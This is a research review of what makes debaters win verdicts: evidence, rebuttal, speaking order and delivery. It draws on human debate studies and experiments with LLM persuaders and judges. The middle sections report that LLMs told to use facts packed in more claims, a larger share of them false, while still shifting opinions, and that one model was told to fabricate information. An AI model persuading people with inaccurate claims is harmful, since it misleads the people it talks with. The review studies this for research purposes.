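The agreement columns matter for any experiment that relies on a few lay raters. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the crowd did almost as well as experts, though agreement was limited on every dimension. Agreement was lowest on whether an argument rebuts enough counter-arguments, where the averaged lay ratings matched the experts' less than expected by chance (−0.17). They also split the ten ratings of each argument into two groups of five. The two groups' averages agreed with the experts at 0.43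 and 0.28 for overall quality, and at 0.38 and 0.05 for cogency. They judged five ratings per argument too few to be reliable.

Belluzzo and colleagues had five raters score each whole debate on a finer scale, so the agreement could be better or worse than this. With 100 debates, much of the noise would also cancel out in average scores, but not in the weights of a regression that predicts one rater's verdict from the other raters' scores. Suppose that only convincingness affects verdicts, and that true convincingness varies as much as clarity and has a correlation of 0.5 with it. If half of the variation in measured convincingness is error and clarity is measured without error, clarity will receive about two-thirds as much weight per point as convincingness, despite having no effect. This happens because clarity is correlated with the part of true convincingness that the noisy scores miss.

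Noise in convincingness can therefore make clarity look more important than it is, while an indirect effect can make it look less important. The lay ratings don't show clearly which quality is noisier. Lay people agreed with experts more about clarity than about cogency when the ratings were simply averaged, but more about cogency when the calculation favoured reliable raters. Researchers could estimate the noise from the disagreement among their own five raters and correct the weights for it. They would still have to change the wording of a speech without changing its arguments to separate clarity's indirect effect from the other explanations.

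## Knowledge of the issue and use of evidence

Most judges cannot check a debater's facts during a speech, so they can only judge how much the speaker seems to know. If a speaker says that lower speed limits cut road deaths by 12%, for example, the judge cannot tell whether the true figure is 12% or 2%.

A judge's score for issue knowledge measures what the judge believes about the debaters. It matches what they know only if their knowledge gets into the speech and the judge recognises it there. Suppose a marine biologist debates fishing quotas with a student who read up on the subject the night before. The biologist spends most of her time explaining one mechanism and says that estimates of fish stocks vary. The student recites nine figures, two of them wrong. Although the biologist knows more, a judge who misses the two errors may well give the student the higher score because he displayed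 more knowledge.

Knowing more about the issue may not help a debater persuade judges. Speaking time is short, so experts leave out most of what they know. WUDC judges are also expected to assess arguments as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would, which removes part of a specialist's advantage. And a listener may mistake a wrong figure for expertise if the speaker delivers it fluently.

Researchers could test debaters on the subject before the debate, have fact-checkers count the true and false claims in the transcript, and compare how well each measure predicts the judges' scores. Without the test, researchers can't tell whether a high score for issue knowledge reflects expertise or a good memory for figures.

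### Sources and figures in online debates

In *Measures of Argument Strength*, Youk, Malik and colleagues (2024) studied the qualities that successful debaters show, using 7,961 debates from Debate.org and 42,716 judgments of which side was more convincing. These judgments are close to verdicts, although convincingness was only one of the four things people voted on.

Youk and colleagues used a computer to measure two kinds of argument strength. "Value-free" strength depends only on the text. It is based on how often a side cites sources, how specific it is about quantities, how many different words it uses and how abstract its language is. "Value-driven" strength also depends on how the moral values in a side's arguments compare with the values that matter to the judges, so the same speech can be stronger for one judge than for another.

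The side that cited more sources was more likely to seem convincing, but so was the side that was less specific about quantities. The more convincing side also tended to use more varied and more abstract wording. In a second analysis, judges were also more likely to choose the side whose arguments more closely matched their own moral values.

The opposite results for sources and figures are surprising, because both normally count as evidence. A named source lets the judge rely on someone else's authority, while a precise figure may mean little to her unless the debater explains whether it is large or small. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in public debates, where weak topics tended to contain more numbers. Perhaps debaters use figures when they have no good reason to offer, in which case leaving the figures out would not help them.

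With this many judgments, even a tiny association would be statistically significant. There were about 5.4 judgments per debate, and if judgments of the same debate correlate at 0.2, the data are equivalent to about 23,000 independent judgments, enough to distinguish a 51% chance of winning from an even chance. So a significant result for citations doesn't mean that citing sources wins many debates. The association may also arise because better debaters cite more.

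### Adding a source and nothing else

Experiments can separate the effect of citing a source from the skill of the person citing it. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998), a meta-analysis, pools the results of many experiments in which people received one of two versions of a message. Both versions gave the same information, but only one named its source. Some researchers changed nothing else, while others also changed other features.

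The researchers measured persuasion through changes in opinion, agreement with the message, or intentions to act. Some also measured how credible the communicator seemed. None of these outcomes is a verdict in a debate. The table gives the average correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| What differed between the versions | Persuasion | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the naming of sources | 0.073 (0.018 to 0.128) | 0.169 (0.028 to 0.311) |
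| Naming of sources and other features | 0.050 (−0.043 to 0.144) | 0.009 (−0.170 to 0.188) |
| All comparisons | 0.064 (0.014 to 0.114) | 0.077 (−0.053 to 0.206) |

A correlation of 0.073 is small. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a random person who saw the sources would be more persuaded than a random person who didn't about 54% of the time. The average correlation for credibility, 0.169, corresponds to about 60%, but it comes from only four comparisons with 553 participants.

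The credibility result is relevant to issue knowledge because the measures included how competent the communicator seemed. Both versions contained the same facts about the issue, but naming the sources made the communicator look better informed, or at least more trustworthy.

*Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* did not find that naming sources helps most when the audience distrusts the speaker at the start, though the evidence on this was thin. We would expect that pattern if sources persuade by making the speaker more credible. It is also unclear how much the quality of the source matters. Most of the experiments used sources that the audience would probably respect, and the few that varied the quality had conflicting results. In one, citing poor sources seemed to do worse than citing none, while in another even sources with low credibility helped.

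Other researchers have compared statistics with stories, such as one patient's experience. Allen and Preiss concluded from a 1997 meta-analysis that statistics are more persuasive, and Allen, Bruflat and colleagues tested that conclusion experimentally in *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence*. Later work suggests that which is more persuasive depends on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis about health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, but stories had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, likewise found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances, and was stronger when the message had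 a local framing.

These outcomes are also opinions and intentions rather than verdicts. The results for beliefs and attitudes, which mostly favour statistics, are the closer comparison because a debate judge doesn't have to act on the arguments afterwards. They need not contradict Youk and colleagues, since the experiments compared statistics with stories, whereas a debater on Debate.org who left out a figure may have used a cited source or a general principle instead.

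### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger study, of conversations rather than debates. (Hackenburg was also the first author of the separate 2026 study with champion debaters.) They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study therefore measured changes of opinion, and no opponent challenged the LLM.

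Each LLM received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others added a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values, and one was to concentrate on facts and evidence. The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. The instruction to use facts moved them by 10.6, the most of the eight, while appeals to moral values moved them less than the basic instruction did.

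Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. On a sample of messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because each part of the study had only eight instructions.

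The researchers randomised the instruction, not the number of claims. An LLM that concentrates on facts may also write more or sound more confident, and either could make it more persuasive. In another part of the study, a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from 12 options at each turn. This made Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those 2.3 points. Information density is probably an important part of what made the LLMs persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it explains only 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all their experimental conditions.

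### Fewer of the claims were true

An LLM with access to web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its average scores for a sample of messages correlated at 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, the cutoff for counting as accurate. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers told the most persuasive models to focus on facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
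|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Very roughly, a participant received 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones instead of 8 and 2. Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its training and its instruction. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They also contained more claims (22.1 compared with 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (29.7% compared with 16.0%).

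The participants moved further towards the LLM's position even though more of its claims were wrong. A debate judge who cannot look anything up is no better protected from false claims. She may reward a debater for knowledge that is partly false, and her score for issue knowledge will not show the errors.

It is less clear that the false claims helped persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of Llama 3.1 405B, the model family that Belluzzo and colleagues used, to include fabricated information. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that chance could easily explain. This was a weak test, however, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more inaccurate claim in every 40.

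When they held the total number of claims constant, they also found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. With the total fixed, each additional false claim replaces a true one, so if the swap makes no difference, the false claim persuaded as well as the true one would have. The result counts against false claims having a special advantage, but it doesn't show that they fail to persuade, and it leaves open whether listeners noticed them.

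Training models to persuade did not always make them less accurate. When the researchers trained Llama models on successful conversations from an earlier part of the study, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness barely changed.

### The same instruction with newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the instruction to use facts with newer LLMs and found no overall benefit. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American policies: a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The main outcome was again opinion, measured as the share of participants who sided with the LLM after talking with it, compared with a group that had no such conversation.

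In the first experiment, the instruction to use facts raised that share by 19.6 percentage points on immigration, while a plain instruction to persuade raised it by 21.0. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 and 13.3. The second experiment, in November 2025, showed large differences between models. The effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20.4 points with the plain instruction to 11.0 with the instruction to use facts, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and xAI's Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7. The fall for GPT is better supported than the gains for Claude and Grok, because the older GPT-4.1 also dropped in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, while Claude and Grok gained less than one point.

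Chen and colleagues also had an LLM score 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies, including the use of named sources, evidence and numbers. Each extra point on that strategy was associated with a change of only 0.007 on the five-point opinion scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the score combines sources and numbers. If sources help and specific numbers hurt, as the associations in Youk and colleagues' debates suggest, the two effects could cancel out.

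People changed their opinions less in conversations where the LLM acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs. This may be because the LLM hedged more with people who were already resisting. But if hedging itself makes a speaker less persuasive, the marine biologist hurt their case by admitting that estimates of fish stocks vary.

Nobody in these experiments was assigned to expose false claims, as an opponent in a debate is. Suppose Ana makes 8 claims, all true, and Ben makes 20, of which 8 are false. If the judge gives a point for each claim she believes, and she believes them all, Ben wins 20 to 8. If each false claim that Ana exposes counts as minus one point for Ben instead of plus one, she has to expose 6 of the 8 to tie. She would need to know that they were false and have time to say so.

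## Rebuttal and response to the opponent

A judge who cannot check facts depends on the opponent to challenge weak claims as well as false ones. Under WUDC rules, judges should give an argument some credit unless it is wildly implausible or contradictory, or another team successfully rebuts it. Judges may not supply the rebuttal themselves, even if they can see what it would be. An argument also keeps its full force if the debate moves on without answering it. If the opening team gives good reasons for a policy and everyone ignores them, WUDC says that team should very often beat the teams on the other side.

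With four teams in a debate, some never get the chance to answer each other. Judges then have to estimate how well an argument would have withstood a challenge, though WUDC treats this as a last resort. A speaker who keeps refusing questions from a team with relevant arguments also loses credit, because avoiding a challenge doesn't show that the speaker's case would have survived it.

### One case, two verdicts

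Suppose two people debate whether a city should make its buses free. The For side argues that this would take 10,000 car journeys a day off the roads. The Against side replies that fares pay for the evening service, which would have to stop. Both arguments are sound, and the judge thinks the fall in traffic matters more. Then the Against side objects that most new passengers would be people who now walk or cycle, so traffic would hardly change.

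If For spends its last speech praising quiet streets, the objection stands. The judge compares a tiny fall in traffic with the loss of every evening bus, and she votes for Against. If For instead replies that the busiest routes start eight kilometres from the centre, too far for most people to walk, then most of their new passengers would otherwise drive. Unless Against has an answer, most of the 10,000 journeys count again and For wins.

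For's opening speech was identical in both versions, so a judge who rated its convincingness right after hearing it would have given it the same score in each. But by the end of the debate, she would find For's case more convincing in the version with the reply. A regression that included her final rating of convincingness could therefore give rebuttal a weight near zero, as it could with clarity, even though the reply decided the verdict.

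The best evidence on how much rebuttal matters comes from transcripts and recordings of public debates.

### Tracing ideas from one side to the other

Zhang and colleagues measured how debaters respond to each other by tracking words across the three rounds of Intelligence Squared debates. Each debater, usually an expert on the topic, first gives a prepared seven-minute speech. The teams then spend about half an hour answering questions and attacking each other's points. Finally, each debater has two minutes for closing remarks.

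The program began with the prepared speeches, which the sides gave before they had interacted. It removed common words such as "the" and found the 20 words that most distinguished each side from the other, which Zhang and colleagues call the side's talking points. The statistic discounts differences that rest on only a few uses, so a word that one side used 12 times and the other 3 times ranks above a word that one side used twice and the other never. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the For side's talking points included "debt", "boomer" and "college", and the Against side's included "economy", "volunteer" and "engage".

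For each round, the program then calculated two shares:

self-coverage = uses of the side's own talking points / all its content words

opponent-coverage = uses of the opponent's talking points / all its content words

Suppose a side spoke 2,000 content words in the discussion, of which 80 were its own talking points and 30 were its opponent's. Its self-coverage would be 4% and its opponent-coverage 1.5%. In the debate about millennials, the Against side opened by saying that 73% of millennials volunteered for a nonprofit in 2012. The For side later replied that they volunteer to get into college or because their high school requires it. The For side's opponent-coverage rose each time it said "volunteer".

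When the discussion began, debaters used their own talking points less and their opponents' more, though their own still came up more often. Winners cut back on their own points slightly more than losers did, but the difference was weak (p = 0.08). Winners also moved further away from both sides' talking points combined (p = 0.05). So winners did not stand out by returning to their opponents' prepared case.

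Winners and losers differed more clearly in how they handled ideas that came up during the discussion. Zhang and colleagues defined a discussion point as a word that one side introduced in that round and the other side then used at least twice. Only 3% of new words met this definition, or about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did (p < 0.01). For example, when the side against the motion called millennials "digital natives", the side for it answered that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made them so.

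Zhang and colleagues conclude that winners were probably more active in contesting what the other side said. Taking up an opponent's idea could also be a sign of weakness, if it means letting the opponent choose the topic, so annotators read a sample of the exchanges to see what debaters were doing. Of the 37 discussion points they accepted as valid, opponents challenged 26 and supported 7, and the other 4 were unclear.

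That is a reasonable reading. The annotators found that debaters usually pick up a point in order to dispute it, but they did not compare winners with losers, so their check doesn't show whether winners disputed points more often or gave better answers. A debater is also more likely to take up a point when she has a good reply, so part of the association may come from having the stronger case.

These features predicted the winner 63% of the time without using the closing speeches. That is only about three more debates than laughter and applause predicted correctly. The number of words and turns did no better than chance, so winners weren't just talking more. The features the program selected most often were the number of discussion points a side took up, which counted in its favour, and its continued use of prepared talking points, which counted against it.

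Wang and colleagues' topic-strength model also became more accurate when it included responses to the opponent. But it used mostly the same debates, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

Engaging more with an opponent may not always be better. *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* (Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Replying to the poster improved a commenter's chances of persuading them, but only up to a threshold. Perhaps long exchanges happen mostly with posters who are resisting persuasion.

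### Thirty-seven debates on Danish television

Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998), in *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*, studied a much wider range of behaviour in *Town Parliament*, a Danish television series that broadcast 37 one-hour debates between 1975 and 1985 on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 18. Each debater questioned three witnesses of their own for four minutes each, and the opponent then cross-examined each witness for three minutes. The audience was a random sample of 100 citizens of Silkeborg, a town whose party preferences matched the country's. They voted yes, no or undecided after the two debaters had briefly presented their views, and again after the closing speeches.

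Kock and colleagues used recordings of 31 debates to note whether each debater showed particular features of voice, gesture, style, evidence and strategy. As in an Oxford-style debate, the winner was the debater who gained more votes, so the study measured stance shifts. For each feature, the researchers took the debates in which only one debater showed it and counted how often that debater won. The table gives some of the results, leaving out ties.

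| Feature of the debater or team | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the questioning of witnesses on a point of their own | 19 | 2 |
| Firm gestures that stressed key points | 13 | 2 |
| Intense gaze at suitable moments | 11 | 0 |
| Stated the limits of their claim in the closing speech | 12 | 3 |
| Rested the case on one main reason | 11 | 3 |
| Gave several separate reasons | 2 | 12 |
| Gave more relevant, weighty examples than the opponent | 12 | 5 |
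| Used more statistics than the opponent | 4 | 7 |
| Appealed to abstract values more than the opponent | 0 | 10 |
| Accused the opponent of a hidden agenda | 2 | 7 |
| Was more hostile than the opponent | 4 | 4 |
| Got more laughter than the opponent | 6 | 14 |
| Spoke in a monotonous voice | 1 | 10 |

Kock and colleagues did not code rebuttal itself. The nearest feature they coded is "having the last word", which is at the top of the table. A debater had the last word by leading a witness to the exact answer that made the point, or by finishing with a remark that made it. The term does not refer to speaking last in the debate. Debaters without this skill ran out of questions, or tried for a strong ending but let the witness deliver one first. Like rebuttal, it is a skill in live exchange, but a debater could have it without answering the opponent's main argument.

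Speakers can head off objections by stating the limits of their claims. In the debate on restricting abortion, the speaker for restriction said the issue was not whether abortions should happen at all, but whether they should be available for any reason, however trivial. A listener who thought some abortions were necessary could then agree with him without giving up that view.

Kock and colleagues suggest from the overall pattern that fair and thoughtful argument tends to win debates like these. Their typical winner presses one point, supports it with detailed examples, insists on it during questioning and asks the audience to accept only a limited claim. They trace the winning features to precision, firmness, energy and commitment.

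The results fit "thoughtful" better than "fair". Debaters who gave detailed examples did well and those who appealed to abstract values did badly, which suggests that audiences wanted to know what a proposal would do in practice. The best evidence for fairness is that debaters who accused their opponents of hidden motives won 2 debates and lost 7, which could easily be chance. Hostile debaters won as often as they lost. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports a similar result for advocates for science who answer misinformation on social media. Several of the strongest results in the Danish debates were about delivery, such as firm gestures and an intense gaze, which a debater can use while arguing unfairly.

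Kock and colleagues also coded the debates themselves, knowing who had won. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed, and they argue that they had no hypothesis to protect, but they accept that this doesn't completely remove the risk of bias. Some features leave plenty of room for hindsight, because coders have to decide whether an example is weighty, whether a gaze comes at a suitable moment and whether an interrogation ends strongly. Knowing that a debater won may change these judgments.

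Chance alone would produce at least 19 wins in 21 debates about once in 9,000 tries. But if knowing the results led the coders to credit the winner instead of the loser with the last word in five of those debates, the true record would be 14 wins and 7 losses, which chance would match or beat about 9% of the time. Coders who didn't know the results could settle the matter, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did for the strength of arguments.

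With roughly 40 features and only 31 recorded debates, a few associations would probably reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Kock and colleagues call the study exploratory and use p-values only to describe how well each feature matched the votes. They also fitted a decision tree, which sorts debaters by a series of yes-or-no questions. Among the debaters with complete data, everyone who had the last word, avoided giving several separate reasons and did not speak in a monotone won, but this rule was only tested on the debates used to build it. Zhang and colleagues predicted each debate with a model trained without that debate's result. This is a much harder test, so their 63% accuracy is a better guide to how predictable debates are.

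Findings from one debate series may not apply to another. In the American debates, winners got more laughter than losers during the discussion, but in the Danish ones, the side that got more laughter usually lost. The difference could be due to national taste, the courtroom format, the decades between the series, or simply the small number of debates.

How votes moved may explain why moderate claims did well in Denmark. In the 20 debates with detailed records, an average of only 10 of the 100 voters were undecided at the start, and about 8 of these later took a side. About 9 others switched sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If all the movement in an average debate went one way, switches would change the margin by 18 votes and undecided voters would change it by only 8. Debaters therefore have good reason to address people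 who already hold the opposing view, and so to deal with their objections.

### Raising the objection yourself

Experiments on single messages can test whether dealing with objections makes a message more persuasive. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion. A two-sided message also mentions arguments against the conclusion, and either refutes them or leaves them unanswered.

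Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, a meta-analysis in Communication Yearbook (1999), compared one-sided messages with two-sided messages that either refuted the opposing arguments or only mentioned them. On topics other than advertising, messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Messages that only mentioned them were less persuasive than one-sided ones and about as credible. Another meta-analysis also found that two-sided messages did better than one-sided ones if they included a refutation and worse if they didn't. The benefit therefore seems to come from refuting the opposing arguments rather than from looking balanced.

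In the debate about buses, the For side could use this approach by mentioning the walkers and cyclists in its opening speech and immediately explaining why few of them live on the long routes. Mentioning them without that explanation would be worse than leaving them out.

However, the average effect is probably small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided message, and found that the choice usually made a statistically significant but small difference.

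Rebuttal could matter more in a debate than these experiments suggest. A reader of a one-sided message may never think of the objection, so answering it gains little. In a debate, the opponent presents the objection as forcefully as possible, and the judge hears it whether or not the debater answers. Judges who follow WUDC's rule must also count an unanswered point, while a reader can forget it. Finally, these experiments mostly measured opinions, and a good answer might change a verdict without changing anyone's opinion of the motion.

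### Speaking last

The last speaker can answer everything the opponent has said without being answered. WUDC limits this advantage by forbidding the last speaker to add new arguments, which it acknowledges would often be very persuasive. Judges also ignore anything said more than 15 seconds after the seven-minute limit.

Human voters on Debate.org tended to favour the last speaker. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) examined debates of three to five rounds on the site. The side against the motion, which usually spoke last, won 63% of three-round debates, 55% of four-round debates and 62% of five-round debates. Always picking the last speaker gave the right winner 67.5% of the time, while always picking the side against would have done so at most 63% of the time. If these figures describe the same debates, the side for the motion must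 have won most of the debates in which it spoke last, so the pattern is not just a result of one side having the easier task.

This result could still be partly due to who spoke last. A member who accepted someone else's challenge would normally speak second in each round, and could also have chosen an opponent or a motion that looked easy to beat.

Liu and colleagues also tested two LLM judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a selection of debates in which the last speaker had won exactly half by human vote. Both models tended to pick the last speaker. When the prompt called the sides A and B, GPT-3.5 did so in 816 of 1,284 debates (64%). But when the prompt instead labelled the side for the motion "1" and the side against "-1", GPT-3.5 picked "-1" in most debates, whoever spoke last.

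Claude 3.5 Haiku, the LLM judge in a later experiment, had a similar preference. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four LLMs debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. In the sequential format, the second debater saw the first one's argument before replying in each round. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, and the second debater won significantly more than half of them in five of the six pairings. Carro and colleagues point out that the second debater gets an extra chance to attack and a final word that the opponent can't rebut. They also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round's arguments at the same time, which removes the extra chance to attack. The judge read these arguments in both orders.

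Not all the evidence favours speaking last. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) cites earlier work in which LLM judges tended to prefer the side that spoke first.

Researchers who want to measure the debaters' own qualities should have each debater speak last equally often. If speaking last raised an evenly matched debater's chance of winning to 60%, a debater who always spoke last and won 51% of the time would probably be weaker than their opponent.

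## Clarity, formality and other matters of presentation

A good reply to an opponent does not help if the judge cannot follow it, so good presentation can win debates legitimately by making arguments easier to understand. But a polished speaker may also seem more competent, so that the judge trusts claims she cannot check, or she may simply enjoy listening to him. Both effects would help a bad argument as much as a good one.

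### Votes on argument and on language

On the website DebateArt, two members argue in writing and other members vote. Each voter compares the debaters on arguments, sources, legibility and conduct, may call a tie on any of these, and must explain the choices in detail. Moderators supervise the votes. In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 100 of these debates to test the LLM judge that also scored the contest between Agent4Debate and human debaters. They merged legibility and conduct into one category, language.

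| What voters compared | For won | Tie | Against won | Error in matching the overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 33 | 11 | 56 | 24 |
| Sources | 14 | 67 | 19 | 41 |
| Language | 9 | 66 | 25 | 47 |
| Overall | 37 | 7 | 56 | – |

The last column gives the typical distance (the root mean square) between the result on one criterion and the overall result, counting a win for one side as 0, a tie as 50 and a win for the other as 100. Calling every debate a tie would give a distance of 48, so the language result alone is almost useless for predicting who won.

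The main reason is that the debaters tied on language in 66 debates, compared with 11 for arguments. If both debaters write readable English, even a voter who hates unreadable prose can't choose between them on language.

Language might still matter when debaters differ in how well they use it. Judging from the errors, roughly 30 debates had a winner both on language and overall, and the same side won both about four times in five. The better language may have influenced voters, but good debaters may also write well, and voters who preferred one side may have favoured it on every criterion.

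The scoring system also limits how much language can affect the result. Arguments are worth three points, sources two and language two, so a voter who prefers one side's arguments can give the other side a higher total only by preferring it on both sources and language. The overall result therefore follows the vote on arguments partly because of the site's rules. Clear writing could also have influenced the vote on arguments.

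Liang and colleagues left out unfinished debates and those with very short speeches. These probably included some of the debates in which conduct differed most. They also noticed that voters tended to ignore small differences in language and sources. To imitate this, they had Debatrix call a tie on either criterion when the two debaters' scores, from 1 to 10, were within 3 points. Voters may treat readable prose as a minimum requirement, so that debaters lose points for falling below it but gain none for writing beautifully.

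### What went with high scores for tournament speeches

Written debates leave out the speaker's voice. In *Acoustic-Prosodic, Lexical and Demographic Cues to Persuasiveness in Competitive Debate Speeches* (Interspeech 2021), Nguyen, Vente and colleagues studied voice and wording in 674 speeches from top university tournaments, including the world championships. Trained judges had scored each speech on a scale from 50 to 100, and the scores averaged 78.4 with a standard deviation of 4.1. Each score rates one speaker on a team of two, so it is not a verdict.

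The researchers used regression to predict the scores of speeches that they had not used to fit the model. Wording explained 31% of the variation in scores, and vocal features explained 18%. Facts about the people in the room, such as the speaker's university and the number of women on the panel, explained 24%. Wording and these facts together explained 40%, which would still leave a typical error of about 3.2 points.

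The table uses the published weights to show the change in score associated with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each wording feature, if the others stay the same.

| Feature of the speech | Change in score |
|---|---|
| More characters in total | +1.4 |
| More fillers, such as "um" | −0.8 |
| More nouns | +0.5 |
| Longer words | +0.4 |
| More hedges, such as "sort of" | −0.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the verbal content of a speech predicts its score best. But counts of nouns and fillers describe how a person talks, and none of the verbal features measures whether the reasons are good. The results therefore show that features taken from a transcript predict scores better than pitch and loudness do, but not that substance matters more than presentation.

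### Clarity

Clarity mainly affects a verdict by helping the judge understand the arguments, so the judge's rating of convincingness may already include this effect. NCFCA's judging rules list being easier to follow among the factors judges may consider, along with reasoning, support and refutation.

Researchers often estimate clarity from word and sentence length. One such readability score was among the most important features in Wang and colleagues' model of public debates, both on topics where a side was strong and on those where it was weak. Among the tournament speeches, however, those with longer words tended to score slightly higher.

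Word length is a poor measure of clarity for trained judges, who can follow complicated sentences. "Unemployment" is longer than "jobs" and may be the clearer word. A readability formula also cannot detect when short, simple sentences are in a confusing order. Human ratings of clarity are better at this, although a judge who already agrees with an argument may find it easier to follow.

### Formality

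Formal language could make a debater sound like an expert, or please judges who think debates should have a serious tone. But it doesn't make an argument easier to understand, and may make it harder.

The evidence that formality wins debates is weak. The LLM in Belluzzo and colleagues' experiment won only about half of the verdicts although it scored higher for formality, and the formal words in Wang and colleagues' debates may only have been a sign of strong material. Adding formality, hedging and other features of style and meaning to Wang and colleagues' simpler classifier helped it predict only two more of the 118 debates correctly. Adding the same features to the model that also estimated topic strength raised the number by seven, but formality was only one of the features added.

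Speeches with more nouns and long words, which are both more common in formal speech, tended to score higher in the tournaments. Men's speeches also tended to score higher when a computer rated their style as more analytical, by about 0.7 points for a typical difference in that rating. These differences are small, given that scores typically vary by 4 points between speeches. They could also come from the topic, since a debate on monetary policy requires longer words than one on dating apps.

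### Confidence and hesitation

Confidence could affect the verdict by making a debater seem to know more. Hesitation would then hurt a debater even if all their facts were correct.

Speeches with more fillers got lower scores, as this explanation predicts. But people also say "um" when they don't know what to say next. A debater who has no answer to an objection will probably hesitate, and the judge may mark her down for the missing answer. If so, training her to stop saying "um" would not help much.

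Hedges had a weaker association with low scores, which did not appear in every analysis. In the model that combined wording with facts about speakers and judges, hedges had a small positive weight. But at least one of the published weights for that model is wrong, which makes the others hard to trust. The weight for length is −0.25 per character, so a typical difference in length would lower a speaker's score by about 240 points on a scale that runs only from 50 to 100.

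Confidence might also matter differently for women and men. When Nguyen and colleagues analysed the 199 speeches by women separately, those with more words expressing certainty tended to score higher, by about 0.9 points for a typical difference in use. Such words were not among the top predictors for the 475 speeches by men. Judges may reward certainty more in women, but with only 199 speeches in the separate analysis, the difference could also be due to chance.

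It matters what a debater is unsure about. The winners of the Danish television debates often showed caution by stating the limits of their claims in their closing speeches. Adding "on routes longer than eight kilometres" to the claim that free buses would cut traffic makes it more precise, while adding "sort of" makes it vaguer. A word count might include both phrases as hedging, although only "sort of" leaves the judge unsure what the speaker believes.

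### Length

A longer argument has room for more reasons, but it may also impress a judge who takes length as a sign of effort or knowledge. Wachsmuth compared the two possibilities indirectly, using 304 arguments from debate websites that three experts had scored from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions. A program that used only measures of length, such as the number of words and sentences, predicted overall quality with an average error of 0.36, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the average score. No other type of feature did better, and longer arguments tended to get higher scores.

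Length was especially useful for predicting whether an argument gave enough support for its conclusion, reducing the error from 0.39 to 0.30. For clarity, it reduced the error only from 0.40 to 0.38. If long texts had simply impressed the experts, length should have predicted both scores about equally well, unless the clarity scores were noisier. This suggests that longer arguments scored higher at least partly because they contained more reasons. Wachsmuth nevertheless treats the association as a bias.

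Tournament speakers all have seven minutes, so a speech with more characters is mostly a faster one, or one with fewer pauses. The speeches in Nguyen and colleagues' data averaged 1,522 words, or about 217 words per minute. Character count had the largest association with scores of the five features in the table. This may be because fast speakers fit in more arguments or answer more objections, or because judges admire fluency.

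In the American Oxford-style debates, the number of words predicted the winner no better than chance. The speakers had equal time and addressed a general audience, which may find it harder to follow a fast speaker than tournament judges do. So there is no good reason to expect that saying more always helps.

### Voice and gesture

Delivery could help a debater win in three ways. Judges have to hear the words to understand them, a steady voice may suggest knowledge, and a lively speaker is more enjoyable than a dull one. In the Danish debates, firm gestures and an intense gaze were associated with winning, and a monotonous voice with losing. But the coders already knew who had won, which may have biased their coding.

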